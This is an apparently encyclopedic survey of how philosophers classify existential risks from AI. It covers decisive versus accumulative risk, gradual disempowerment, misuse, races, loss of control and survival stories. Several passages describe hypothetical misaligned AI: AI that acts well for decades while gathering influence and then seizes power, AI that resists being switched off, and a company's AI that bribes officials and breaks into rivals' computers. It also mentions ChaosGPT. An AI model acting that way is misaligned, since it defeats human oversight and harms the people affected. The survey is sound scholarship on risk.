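People who study AI usually separate existential risks from social ones, such as discrimination, surveillance and job losses, because social harms are reversible and more limited in scope. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a machine learning pioneer who left Google to speak openly about existential risk. Hinton said that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious.

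Kasirzadeh argues that if the accumulative hypothesis is right, this sharp separation is a mistake, because social harms can help cause an existential catastrophe. A regulator who protects elections from forged videos may also be reducing existential risk. The hypothesis gives people who consider superintelligence far-fetched a reason to take existential risk seriously, and people who worry about human extinction a reason to care about disinformation.

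The reconciliation is only partial. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, so the two groups could still disagree about which harms deserve the most effort. Discrimination in hiring is wrong whether or not it helps cause the collapse of civilisation, and people who work on it may not want its importance to depend on a disputed forecast. Li and colleagues avoid this by using "accumulative AI risk" for harms that deserve attention alongside existential threats, while allowing that such harms might contribute to a later catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also adapts the terms, listing both decisive and accumulative risks as "systemic" risks, which it separates from misalignment, although Kasirzadeh's main example of decisive risk is a misaligned superintelligence.

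Kasirzadeh proposes a different form of governance for each kind of risk. For decisive risk, she recommends central control similar to the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developing it and plans for a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track threats to the banking system. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who adopts Kasirzadeh's distinction, likewise treats financial crises as the model case of accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh would combine the two approaches, because she thinks separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps in which dangers can build up unnoticed.

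She also wants researchers to study how social risks compound into existential threats as much as they study how a superintelligence might fail. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. But the lack of a reason to rank two hypotheses doesn't make them equally likely, and how to divide research effort also depends on what the research could achieve. Her proposal for monitoring is easier to defend, because power grids and banks that can withstand a shock are worth having even if the collapse they prevent would last only twenty years.

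## Whether decisive versus accumulative is one distinction or several

The names of Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses suggest a difference in speed, but her examples also differ in other ways. The paperclip maximiser is a single machine that seeks power, and once people are gone it is still running and in control. In the MISTER story, many ordinary AI systems do the damage, none of them needs to want power, and after the collapse nobody is in control. The pair therefore bundles together answers to at least four questions:

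- Does the catastrophe happen suddenly or slowly?
- Does one AI system cause it, or do many?
- Does any AI system seek power?
- Does it end in collapse, or in a stable order that people don't control?

Two possible answers to each of the four questions give sixteen combinations, and Kasirzadeh's examples illustrate two of them. Cappelen and colleagues call distinctions of this kind cross-cutting, and cases that mix the answers aren't hard to find, though some of the other combinations may be too unlikely to matter.

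| Case | Sudden or slow? | One system or many? | Does an AI seek power? | How does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems gather influence for decades, then act | Slow preparation, sudden end | Either | Yes | AI systems in stable control |
| AI triggers a nuclear war, with no superintelligence | Sudden | One is enough | No | Collapse |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow throughout | Many | It needn't | Stable loss of human control |
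| MISTER | Slow preparation, sudden end | Many | It needn't | Collapse |

Suppose the misaligned systems behave well for thirty years because they would lose an open conflict. Companies and governments find them useful and let them run more and more factories, banks and weapons. Then the systems seize power within a week. Kasirzadeh graphs the severity of disruption over time under each hypothesis. The decisive line jumps when a superintelligence arrives, while the accumulative line zigzags upwards. On this graph the misaligned systems look decisive, because they disrupt nothing until the last week, but a graph of their influence would climb for thirty years. The MISTER story also combines a long buildup with a sudden end, so speed doesn't separate the two cases. They differ in whether any AI seeks power and in who is in control afterwards.

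Suppose a mediocre AI system for analysing radar data reports an attack that isn't happening, and a government with minutes to decide launches its nuclear missiles. If the survivors could never rebuild, this would be an abrupt existential catastrophe. It doesn't fit the decisive hypothesis, even if that hypothesis is extended to narrower AI with extreme, uncontrollable abilities. It doesn't fit the accumulative hypothesis either if AI had done no earlier damage and society was in good order until then.

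One could reply that the danger had accumulated along with the weapons. Kasirzadeh herself says that each addition to the world's nuclear arsenals slightly heightens global tensions. But she also quotes Ord contrasting nuclear weapons, which pose a risk of "sudden and precipitous catastrophe", with climate change, which is gradual. The two descriptions are compatible, because hers is about how the risk grew and his is about how the harm would arrive, but a scheme that calls each risk either decisive or accumulative can't include both.

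### How people could become unnecessary

The case of gradual disempowerment comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Jan Kulveit and five co-authors ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason they give is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. They give more weight to a less visible reason, that the systems can't run without people. They call a system "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, so an economy, like an AI, can be misaligned.

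In the economy, for example, farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly because they gain from doing so, and customers can pay because they also do useful work. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. People therefore do much of the producing, and their wants direct much of what gets produced.

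Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. Someone using a calculator still had to understand what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI may become better or cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, leaving them no other work to move into. Without a great deal of redistribution, most people would lose their income and, with it, their influence over what the economy produces.

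Companies would have strong reasons to go along with this. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make faster decisions. Copying an AI system is also easier than training a human expert, which takes years. Employers must meet minimum wage and safety standards for people but face few comparable rules for AI systems. If students and employers expect a machine to do a job soon, they invest less in training for it, which makes that outcome more likely.

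The state could lose its dependence on people in a similar way. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate and wages are 60% of income. A general strike puts at least 60% of its revenue at risk, and more if factories stand idle. If wages fall to 5% of income and AI keeps the factories running, a strike puts only 5% at risk. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

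In culture, AI systems could replace people as artists and even as companions, so people would depend less on one another for what they read and for someone to confide in. AI could also give states unprecedented influence over how citizens think and behave, which would make it harder for them to organise.

These changes would reinforce each other. People might try to use the law to protect human jobs, for instance, but companies that profit from automation could spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would make more money. No AI system has to plan any of this. An AI that runs a company might gather resources and lobby politicians, but it could be doing what the owners asked. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI systems seeking power in ways their designers didn't intend, although such systems would make matters worse.

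Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes in the economy. In relative disempowerment, people may remain rich but lose economic influence. For example, if people once received all of the economy's income, and their income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, their share would fall to a tenth. Most economic activity might then serve purposes that mean nothing to them. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. They also count permanent relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level.

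### Would owners keep control?

The argument needs more than the claim that states and companies will stop needing people's labour. Pensioners don't work, but governments still court them because they vote. Shareholders can direct a company without doing any of its work. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the owners might keep a great deal of power even if everyone else lost theirs. That could be terrible, but it would be rule by a few people rather than the disempowerment of humanity.

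Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour may be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee. Owners who tried would also see their companies lose ground to competitors that left more decisions to AI. This argument depends on how much competition remains. It is plausible for firms in a crowded market, but less clear for a monopoly or a government with no serious rival, because either could tolerate some inefficiency.

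Gradual disempowerment explains better than the MISTER story why the loss would be permanent. In the MISTER story, a blackout disables many of the systems that weakened society. In gradual disempowerment, the AI systems keep working, and people lose what they would need to reverse the process, such as votes that count and labour that somebody needs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even murderous regimes of the past depended on people, so people had some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An automated state might not have this limit.

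Jedlička complains that the MISTER story leaves out opposition, and he extends the complaint to *Gradual Disempowerment*. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, but expect the attempt to fail.

His objection to their treatment of revolt is stronger. He says they discuss it only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. He expects a struggle between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost jobs or autonomy because of it. The result may depend on timing, because strikers have the most power while employers still need them, but many people may not feel threatened until much of that power has gone.

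Jedlička points out that resistance may begin before the technology arrives, which suggests that people might act sooner. Expectation alone can lead people to act, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also need the premise that automation will outpace political organisation, which could be true in some countries but not others.

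They also say the disempowerment would be global, whereas Jedlička expects regions with different institutions to diverge. Their argument from competition is weaker for countries than for firms. A firm that costs too much to run goes bankrupt, but a country that keeps people in its offices and ministries can survive being poorer than its neighbours. Their global conclusion therefore depends on showing that automated countries would force the others to follow, perhaps through military pressure.

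One of Jedlička's other points may support the view he criticises. He describes how early decisions can commit a whole industry to a particular technology. In Britain, an Act of Parliament settled a contest between railway gauges in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War hastened the replacement of more than twenty incompatible gauges. He uses such examples to show that politics can redirect a technology, but they also show that a choice may be difficult to reverse once other systems depend on it. If countries reorganise their tax systems, schools and armies around AI, they may find it very hard to go back, even if the original decision could easily have gone the other way.

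### A catastrophe without a trigger

Kasirzadeh's definition of accumulative risk requires a triggering event and a collapse, so gradual disempowerment may not qualify, even though it is slow and involves many AI systems. Relative disempowerment requires neither, and the economy might be growing quickly, with power grids and supply chains that work well. People's influence weakens, but society may remain just as able to withstand shocks.

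Absolute disempowerment comes closer, since people may be starving by the end. Even then, the economy could still function for other purposes.

There might still be a trigger, such as the last election that changed a government's policy or the day a state no longer needed human police. Such an event would mark the point at which people could no longer recover their influence. It wouldn't have to cause a collapse, and it might look unremarkable at the time. Jedlička reports a related scenario by Krook from 2025 that does have a tipping point. Human autonomy declines until people lose control of society to AI systems, but this doesn't destroy the society. A tipping point can therefore occur without the kind of ending that Kasirzadeh's definition requires.

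*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows how easily accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment can be conflated. It defines "gradual or accumulative loss of control" almost as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, including the critical event that triggers a catastrophe. But its example is a version of gradual disempowerment with no critical event, in which widespread use of AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford to survive. The example also leaves out the prosperous version, in which people have enough to live on but little influence.

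The paper's general method is more helpful than this definition. It rates each risk along separate dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one agent or many cause it. It rates gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, while several other dimensions can vary. A reader can therefore record that two risks are alike in one way without having to group them together.

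Kasirzadeh could also drop the trigger and the collapse from her hypothesis. The hypothesis would then be that existential risk can come from a series of smaller changes, which covers both MISTER and gradual disempowerment. But much of her analysis concerns how a disturbance spreads, grows and pushes a fragile system over a threshold. A society that runs smoothly while people lose control of it needs a different explanation, so the broader hypothesis would include more cases but explain less about them.

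### What Ord means by a decisive event

Kasirzadeh's main textual evidence for the decisive view is a passage in which Ord treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event. She quotes him as adding that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history" and "the point where we failed".

She cites page 20 of a work that her reference list identifies as Ord's piece in the United Nations' 2020 Human Development Report. That seems to be a slip, because the list places the piece on pages 106 to 111. Even if it were numbered separately, it would have no page 20, since the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked, describes it as seven pages long. The passage more probably comes from *The Precipice*, Ord's other 2020 work in her list.

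"Decisive event" can mean an event that settles humanity's future, however long its effects take to appear. Some passages in *The Precipice* support this reading, although words like "event" and "moment" suggest something quick when taken alone.

A post for the research group Convergence Analysis collects several relevant passages from Ord. He says that our actions now might all but lock in a climate disaster for the distant future. The existential catastrophe could then be happening now, because this is when humanity's potential is destroyed. His estimate of the risk over the next hundred years includes catastrophes with delayed effects if the point of no return falls within that period. He also says that permanently locking in the current state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate a child,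 who doesn't suffer immediately but may face catastrophic long-term results.

Ord doesn't treat collapse as essential to an existential catastrophe either. In a 2019 talk about the book, he describes "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime rules everyone and stays in power indefinitely. He counts this as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the permanent ruin of civilisation.

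On this reading, the MISTER story could also contain a decisive event. If society could still have recovered before the attack on the power grids but not afterwards, the attack was the point where humanity failed. If the collapse was already inevitable, that point came earlier. Kasirzadeh might answer that Ord explicitly excludes combinations of events that are bad in sum. But a single decisive event can have many causes, and years of disinformation and unemployment could have helped cause this one. Ord's definition is therefore poor evidence for a view that excludes accumulation.

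Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit in, because it may have no clear point of no return. Suppose that the chance of people ever regaining their influence begins at 100% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. It drops below 50% after seven years and below 10% after twenty-two. No single year makes a dramatic difference, so the date of the catastrophe depends on which threshold one chooses. Greaves asks whether to define a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects beforehand, and on the second approach the loss is spread over all those years. Ord's talk of a single event doesn't suit such a case well. But that is a problem about dating the loss, and it would arise even if the whole decline took a month.

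This differs from a case in which there is a point of no return but nobody notices it. Paul Christiano, whose scenarios Convergence Analysis also mentions, writes that there may be no discrete point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. He is describing what people recognise, and humanity's future could still have been settled on a particular day without their agreeing on it.

### Two typical routes

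Kasirzadeh could accept much of this and reply that she never meant to cover everything. She says that other causal pathways to existential catastrophe may exist, and that her framework could help researchers investigate them. The graph is also only schematic. On this defence, the two hypotheses describe typical routes, and a case that fits neither does not refute the distinction between them.

The answers to the four questions might cluster because they depend partly on how capable and coordinated the AI systems are. A single system powerful enough to defeat everyone can act quickly and will still be there afterwards to keep control. Many weaker systems without a common plan can't do this, so they are more likely to cause a catastrophe through harms that build up, and they may leave nobody in charge. These differences would explain much of the contrast between the paperclip maximiser and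 MISTER.

But the connections are loose. A powerful system may prefer to wait if acting early is risky, and many systems without a common plan could produce an economy that keeps running but in which people no longer matter. A weak system can cause a sudden disaster if someone connects it to powerful weapons. So the defence supports using the pair to introduce two important possibilities, but a reader who learns that a risk is "accumulative" can't safely infer the other three answers.

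This matters for Kasirzadeh's governance proposals, which would leave some gaps. The bodies that watch each sector for disruptions might see nothing wrong with misaligned systems that behave perfectly while they gather influence. In gradual disempowerment, they might see rising productivity and report it as good news. To notice the danger, someone would have to measure how much influence people still have, for example by tracking how far governments depend on taxes from wages. Rules for the most advanced AI might not apply to the mediocre radar system. It would help more to require officers to check its warnings against independent evidence before anyone can order a launch.

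## Sorting by the source of the danger: misuse, races and loss of control

A false radar warning, a terrorist's virus and a machine built to make paperclips could each cause a sudden catastrophe, but they require very different precautions. Some authors therefore sort the risks by where the danger comes from.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, a chapter of the Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics, Vold and Harris (2021) examine three reasons for concern. The first is the control problem, that AI might become powerful while being indifferent to human values. The second is the danger that arises when companies or states race to develop AI. The third is weaponization, which includes the use of AI by malicious people, autonomous weapons and an AI that itself turns malicious. They spend most of the chapter on the control problem because it is new with AI, whereas people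 have turned many other technologies into weapons.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two pathways to extinction in the literature. The first is accidents and misuse, though the paper's examples are all of misuse, mostly with biological and chemical weapons. In the second, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Accounts of this second pathway usually assume AI with abilities at least as general as a person's, which the first pathway doesn't require.

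Philosophers also borrow two schemes from people who work on AI policy and safety. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguish misuse, accidents and structure, meaning the incentives and circumstances that push people towards risky choices. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list four sources: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The table shows where four cases would fall.

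| Case | Vold and Harris | Swoboda and colleagues | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to design a virus | Weaponization | Accidents and misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A misaligned system seizes power | Control problem | Conflicting AI goals | Accident | Rogue AIs |
| An AI-controlled weapon malfunctions | Weaponization | Accidents and misuse | Accident | AI race or organizational risks |
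| Fear of losing a race starts a nuclear war | Race dynamics | No clear place | Structure | AI race |

The schemes differ most in how they treat accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define an accident as harm from an AI system behaving in unintended ways, which covers a misaligned superintelligence as well as a car crash. Swoboda and colleagues contrast accidents with AI systems that have harmful goals. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute accidents mainly to failures in organizations, as at Chernobyl. So whether "most of the risk is accidental" could mean that misaligned AI is the main danger depends on which definition is used.

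Negligence is also hard to place. A self-driving Uber car involved in a fatal crash in 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared it would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers didn't want a crash, but it is odd to call the result simply an accident. In the comments on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one reader suggests using the law's finer distinctions between intended harm, known side effects, recklessness, negligence and true accidents. Part of the dispute is about what "accident" means. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

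The Uber case also shows why structure is a poor third category alongside misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that people who discuss misuse and accidents tend to consider only the last step before the harm. A structural analysis includes earlier steps, such as the commercial pressure on the engineers, so the crash can be an accident with a structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, and rejects the question of what share of existential risk is "structural".

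### Misuse

The shortest valid argument from misuse has two premises:

1. AI will give some person or group the power to cause an existential catastrophe, whatever others do to stop them.
2. Someone with that power will use it to do so.

Neither premise is about an AI system's goals. Obedient AI may even make misuse easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if we learned that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic, this might raise the probability of catastrophic misuse.

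The misuse argument requires that the same people be both able and willing to cause a catastrophe. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, so it was willing but far from able. They also cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and access to create new pathogens, and they expect AI to multiply that number.

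Suppose, for illustration, that each of those 30,000 people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to use such a weapon. The chance that at least one of them is willing is about 3%. With a hundred times as many people, it is about 95%. This could understate the increase, because years of scientific training may deter some of the people most likely to want to commit mass murder, and an AI assistant would let them skip the training.

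The hardest premise to defend is the first, about ability, because someone who can create a new pathogen can't necessarily end humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which extremists use a leaked AI model to design a virus, and millions die. That would be horrifying, but humanity would very probably recover. They also describe a drug-discovery system that researchers altered to favour toxicity, which produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. But these were designs for molecules, and a chemical weapon doesn't spread from person to person as a virus does. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* raises the same difficulty for a related argument, that AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and widen access to them. It says that technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

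Hendrycks and colleagues worry about misuse by rulers, because AI could let a small group watch and control everyone else without needing millions of willing officials. Nobody would have to design a weapon that kills everyone, and many people in history have been willing to rule this way. But to be an existential catastrophe, the regime would have to last forever. Hendrycks and colleagues note that such regimes have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the death of a dictator, and that AI could provide continuity because it is hard to "kill". If AI kept enforcing a dead ruler's wishes and nobody could change them, the catastrophe would start to look like a loss of control. The scheme of Swoboda and colleagues has little room for such a regime, whether it is classed as misuse or as loss of control, because they take existential risk to be primarily the risk of extinction.

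### Races

A race can contribute to catastrophe by giving people a reason to deploy a dangerous system. Vold and Harris take two examples from Bostrom. Some safety work may be possible only once a system is nearly finished, so a team that pauses to do it could lose its lead. The safe version of a system may also run more slowly than the unsafe one, so a team in a close race could fall behind by using it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next replaces it.

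In all these cases, the race helps explain why anyone would deploy such a system, which is the last of Bales and colleagues' four questions about power-seeking. The race would not cause an existential catastrophe by itself. If the system that won it turned out to be harmless, cutting corners on its safety would have done no existential damage.

A race can also be a cause in itself, however. The argument then has three premises:

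1. A state will come to believe that a rival is about to gain decisive power through AI.
2. It will start a war to prevent this.
3. The war will cause an existential catastrophe.

A race to build AI could cause a war without any AI system misbehaving, or even existing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else. It might need a very large lead, and its rivals could steal its model. But these doubts would prevent a war only if governments shared them, because governments that believe the winner could dominate might go to war just as readily if they are wrong.

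AI could also make nuclear war more likely without a race to build the most advanced systems. States deter attacks partly by hiding weapons that would survive a first strike, for example on submarines. If AI makes the submarines easier to find, a government might fear losing its weapons and fire first in a crisis. Vold and Harris discuss this under race dynamics, but the danger would remain even if every company and state stopped at today's level of AI and used it to search the oceans. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's comparison with the First World War fits this danger better. On one interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped bring about the war by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, even though the trains worked as designed.

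The hardest premise is again about the scale of the harm. Vold and Harris report that experts consider human extinction from nuclear war fairly unlikely, and that extinction would more likely result from the war's effects on land and resources than from the explosions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war in a list of catastrophic risks, but their threshold for catastrophe is 100 million deaths or something morally comparable, so a war could pass it and still leave most of humanity alive.

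Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties pursuing their separate interests end up with a worse result for both, to show why states might race despite the danger. Each side gets 3 points if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2, which they lower to 1 to allow for the extra risks. Racing is still the better choice whatever the other side does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. This changes only if a joint race is worse than losing, which would put its payoff below 0. They mention in a footnote that it might be, since extinction may be worse than a rival's victory. They also argue that cooperation and deterrence could make a rival less likely to race, so neither side has to take the other's choice as fixed.

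### Loss of control

Vold and Harris present the control problem as a numbered argument. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people may be unable to control it. The system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, and AI systems are likely to converge on subgoals that are bad for people. Therefore, it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat.

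This conclusion is much weaker than the ones the other sources need. It may also be possible to build a bomb that would end humanity, but that isn't a reason to expect one. The argument also uses "possible" in two senses, since engineers may have no practical way to build a system that the orthogonality thesis allows. Vold and Harris themselves describe the risk as very improbable.

To reach a catastrophe, the argument needs something like this:

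1. People will deploy an AI system that would kill or permanently disempower humanity in pursuit of its goals if it could.
2. It will be able to.

The argument from loss of control has almost the same form as the one from misuse, with a machine in place of the terrorist, but a different premise is the hardest to defend. Proponents usually support the second premise, that the system could cause an existential catastrophe, by supposing that it is far more capable than people. Most of the difficulty is then in defending the first premise, because, as Thorstad argues, they have to show that the system's goals would lead it to cause one.

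Versions of the argument differ on how AI gains this capability. Swoboda and colleagues include an intelligence explosion as one step in their account of this pathway, so anyone who rejects the explosion must also reject the argument as they state it. Vold and Harris say that more recent versions don't need an explosion, partly because people have their own incentives to keep improving AI.

Vold and Harris also draw the boundary of the control problem oddly. They classify a scenario in which a powerful AI wipes out humanity to stop people from interfering with its objectives as a case of malicious AI, under weaponization, and say it seems to assume something like consciousness or strong intentionality. But the paperclip maximiser has the same reason to kill people, even without malice.

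The organizational risks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could be a further source of danger. The argument would be that an organization will make a mistake with AI and that the mistake will cause an existential catastrophe. The first premise is nearly certain, but the second is very hard to support. Most of the mistakes they describe would cause a catastrophe only in combination with another danger. A leaked model causes no catastrophe until someone misuses it, and neglecting safety research causes one only if the company has also built something dangerous. A false warning that starts a nuclear war is an exception, though the same doubt applies, since humanity might recover.

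### Risk that is intrinsic to AI

Bales and colleagues cover only intrinsic risk, but say that the risks from misuse and human error may be at least as large. They add that the debate about AI, unlike discussions of pandemics or nuclear weapons, depends on questions in decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind. This makes the restriction natural for a philosophy journal, since philosophers can address whether a theorem-proving machine would want money, whereas whether a terrorist could grow a virus is mostly a question for biologists.

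"Intrinsic" seems to mean that the harmful aim comes from the system rather than its user. It can't mean that people play no part, because in Bales and colleagues' argument people compete, ignore warnings and hand over power.

The restriction leaves out terrorists, dictators and preventive war, as well as much of the danger from weaker AI. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe causal pathways to existential risk that don't presuppose any hypothetical future capabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, including misuse, preventive war and gradual disempowerment, and argue that alignment alone would eliminate only the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. A reader who took Bales and colleagues' two arguments for the whole case might instead conclude that humanity would be safe once AI systems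 reliably did what their designers intended.

### A power-seeking goal given on purpose

In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity" and "establish global dominance". The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. Suppose someone gives the same instructions to a system that could carry them out.

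Hendrycks and colleagues classify building a system to seek power as malicious use, because a person chose the goal. Carlsmith's estimate would exclude such a system, since it seeks power as its designer intended, but Bales and colleagues count such cases as a version of the power-seeking problem. Vold and Harris set aside the similar case of a system built to improve itself, on the grounds that it would obviously do so.

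The case shares premises with both arguments. It requires a willing person, who needs only access to a capable system, not the skill to make a weapon. It also requires an AI that can be highly intelligent and still keep a terrible goal, and that can overcome resistance. If anything, alignment must work well enough for the designer to instil that goal, so the case doesn't depend on alignment being difficult.

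Suppose the designer later changes their mind and tells the system to stop. If it stops, it was a tool, and the danger lay in its user. If it resists because being switched off would prevent it from dominating the world, nobody controls it any longer, and everyone else faces the same problem as if the goal had arisen by mistake. Restricting access might have prevented the launch but would not help afterwards.

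The designer needn't be malicious, either. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the AI scientist Richard Sutton's view that "succession to AI is inevitable", and expect that some people will want to free AI systems out of affection or a belief that the systems have rights. In a much more ordinary case, a company might tell an AI system to make it the largest firm in its industry, and the system might bribe officials and take over rivals' computers to do so. The company chose a goal that involves power, but it didn't choose that much power or those methods. Calling this misuse blames the company for more than it intended, while calling it misalignment overlooks that the company asked for power.

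## Sorting by the premise that fails: survival stories

Sorting by source is hard when a danger has several sources, as with the company whose AI system bribes officials. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving open how the harm begins. They take a short argument that AI will lead to catastrophe and sort the futures in which humanity survives by which premise turns out to be false and why.

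### Two premises and four stories

The argument has two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

An AI is "extremely powerful" if it can threaten humanity's survival, so the first premise doesn't specify a level of intelligence. Extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy all count as failing to survive, but loss of control alone doesn't. The time frame is a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's estimate covers only the period to 2070, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

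The first premise fails in two of the survival stories. In technical plateau, the science is too difficult for anyone to build extremely powerful AI systems. In cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the other two stories, such systems exist and the second premise fails. In alignment, their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In oversight, some of them aim to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

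Cappelen and colleagues call this a "Swiss cheese" model, after a standard picture of accident prevention. Each layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens only if a hazard gets through a hole in every layer. They raise a different challenge for each layer.

AI's recent progress and the money and talent behind it challenge the technical plateau story. A sceptic might answer that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising. Even then, AI systems could become dangerous by thinking as people do but much faster, or by being very numerous at roughly human level. Other sceptics argue that language models won't learn to plan just by getting bigger, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles may matter more over decades than over millennia.

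A ban on AI would have to last just as long. Banning only systems stronger than today's would leave a fuzzy boundary, so the alternatives include banning all machine learning or even outlawing programming languages. Each country or company would gain by breaking any ban, while everyone would share the risk. An accident might persuade people to act, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But small accidents may persuade nobody, and larger accidents are less likely to happen. People also get used to harm. For example, cars are still getting larger even though they kill over a million people a year.

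An AI system could count as aligned without sharing human goals. One that cared only about obscure mathematics could leave people alone. Cappelen and colleagues still argue that alignment is less likely to succeed than one might hope, though they don't claim to have proved that it will fail. Companies want AI workers that will help them beat their rivals, most goals require scarce resources, and AI systems may resist people's attempts to control them. If an indifferent system left Earth, its developers would try to build another that stayed and worked. Rory Svarc objects that states with conflicting goals don't inevitably destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that deterrence between states depends on roughly comparable power, which people and a superintelligence wouldn't have.

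Oversight has to be nearly perfect, because every safety measure relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up. If the risk of destruction were 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 5% chance of lasting three thousand. But if the risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the chance of survival would never drop below about 82%.

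AI might help to make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would decline steadily. They expect new capabilities to keep arriving before anyone knows how to control them, and developers who have a safe system to give up some control for more power. Their pessimism about oversight therefore depends on these dangerous periods recurring without becoming much rarer or milder.

The stories can support conflicting policies. Someone who relies on oversight will want to prevent every accident, while someone who relies on a ban may see a prevented accident as a lost chance to win support for it. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt the research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing to use any accident to win support for a ban.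 Vredenburgh worries about a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident, which would treat the victims as a mere means to protect others. In reply to two other critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, Cappelen and colleagues say they support using accidents that happen, but not causing them.

### The probability of doom

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. If $T$, $C$, $A$ and $O$ stand for the success of technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, and $\neg$ means "not", the probability of destruction is

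$$P(D)=P(\neg T)\times P(\neg C\mid \neg T)\times P(\neg A\mid \neg T,\neg C)\times P(\neg O\mid \neg T,\neg C,\neg A).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. They calculate the result for several imaginary readers. The first four rows show the probability each reader assigns to a story succeeding if the earlier ones have failed.

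| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

The last row multiplies the chances of failure. For the alignment fan, that is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. (The caption to the paper's own table multiplies the chances of success by mistake, though the results are correct.)

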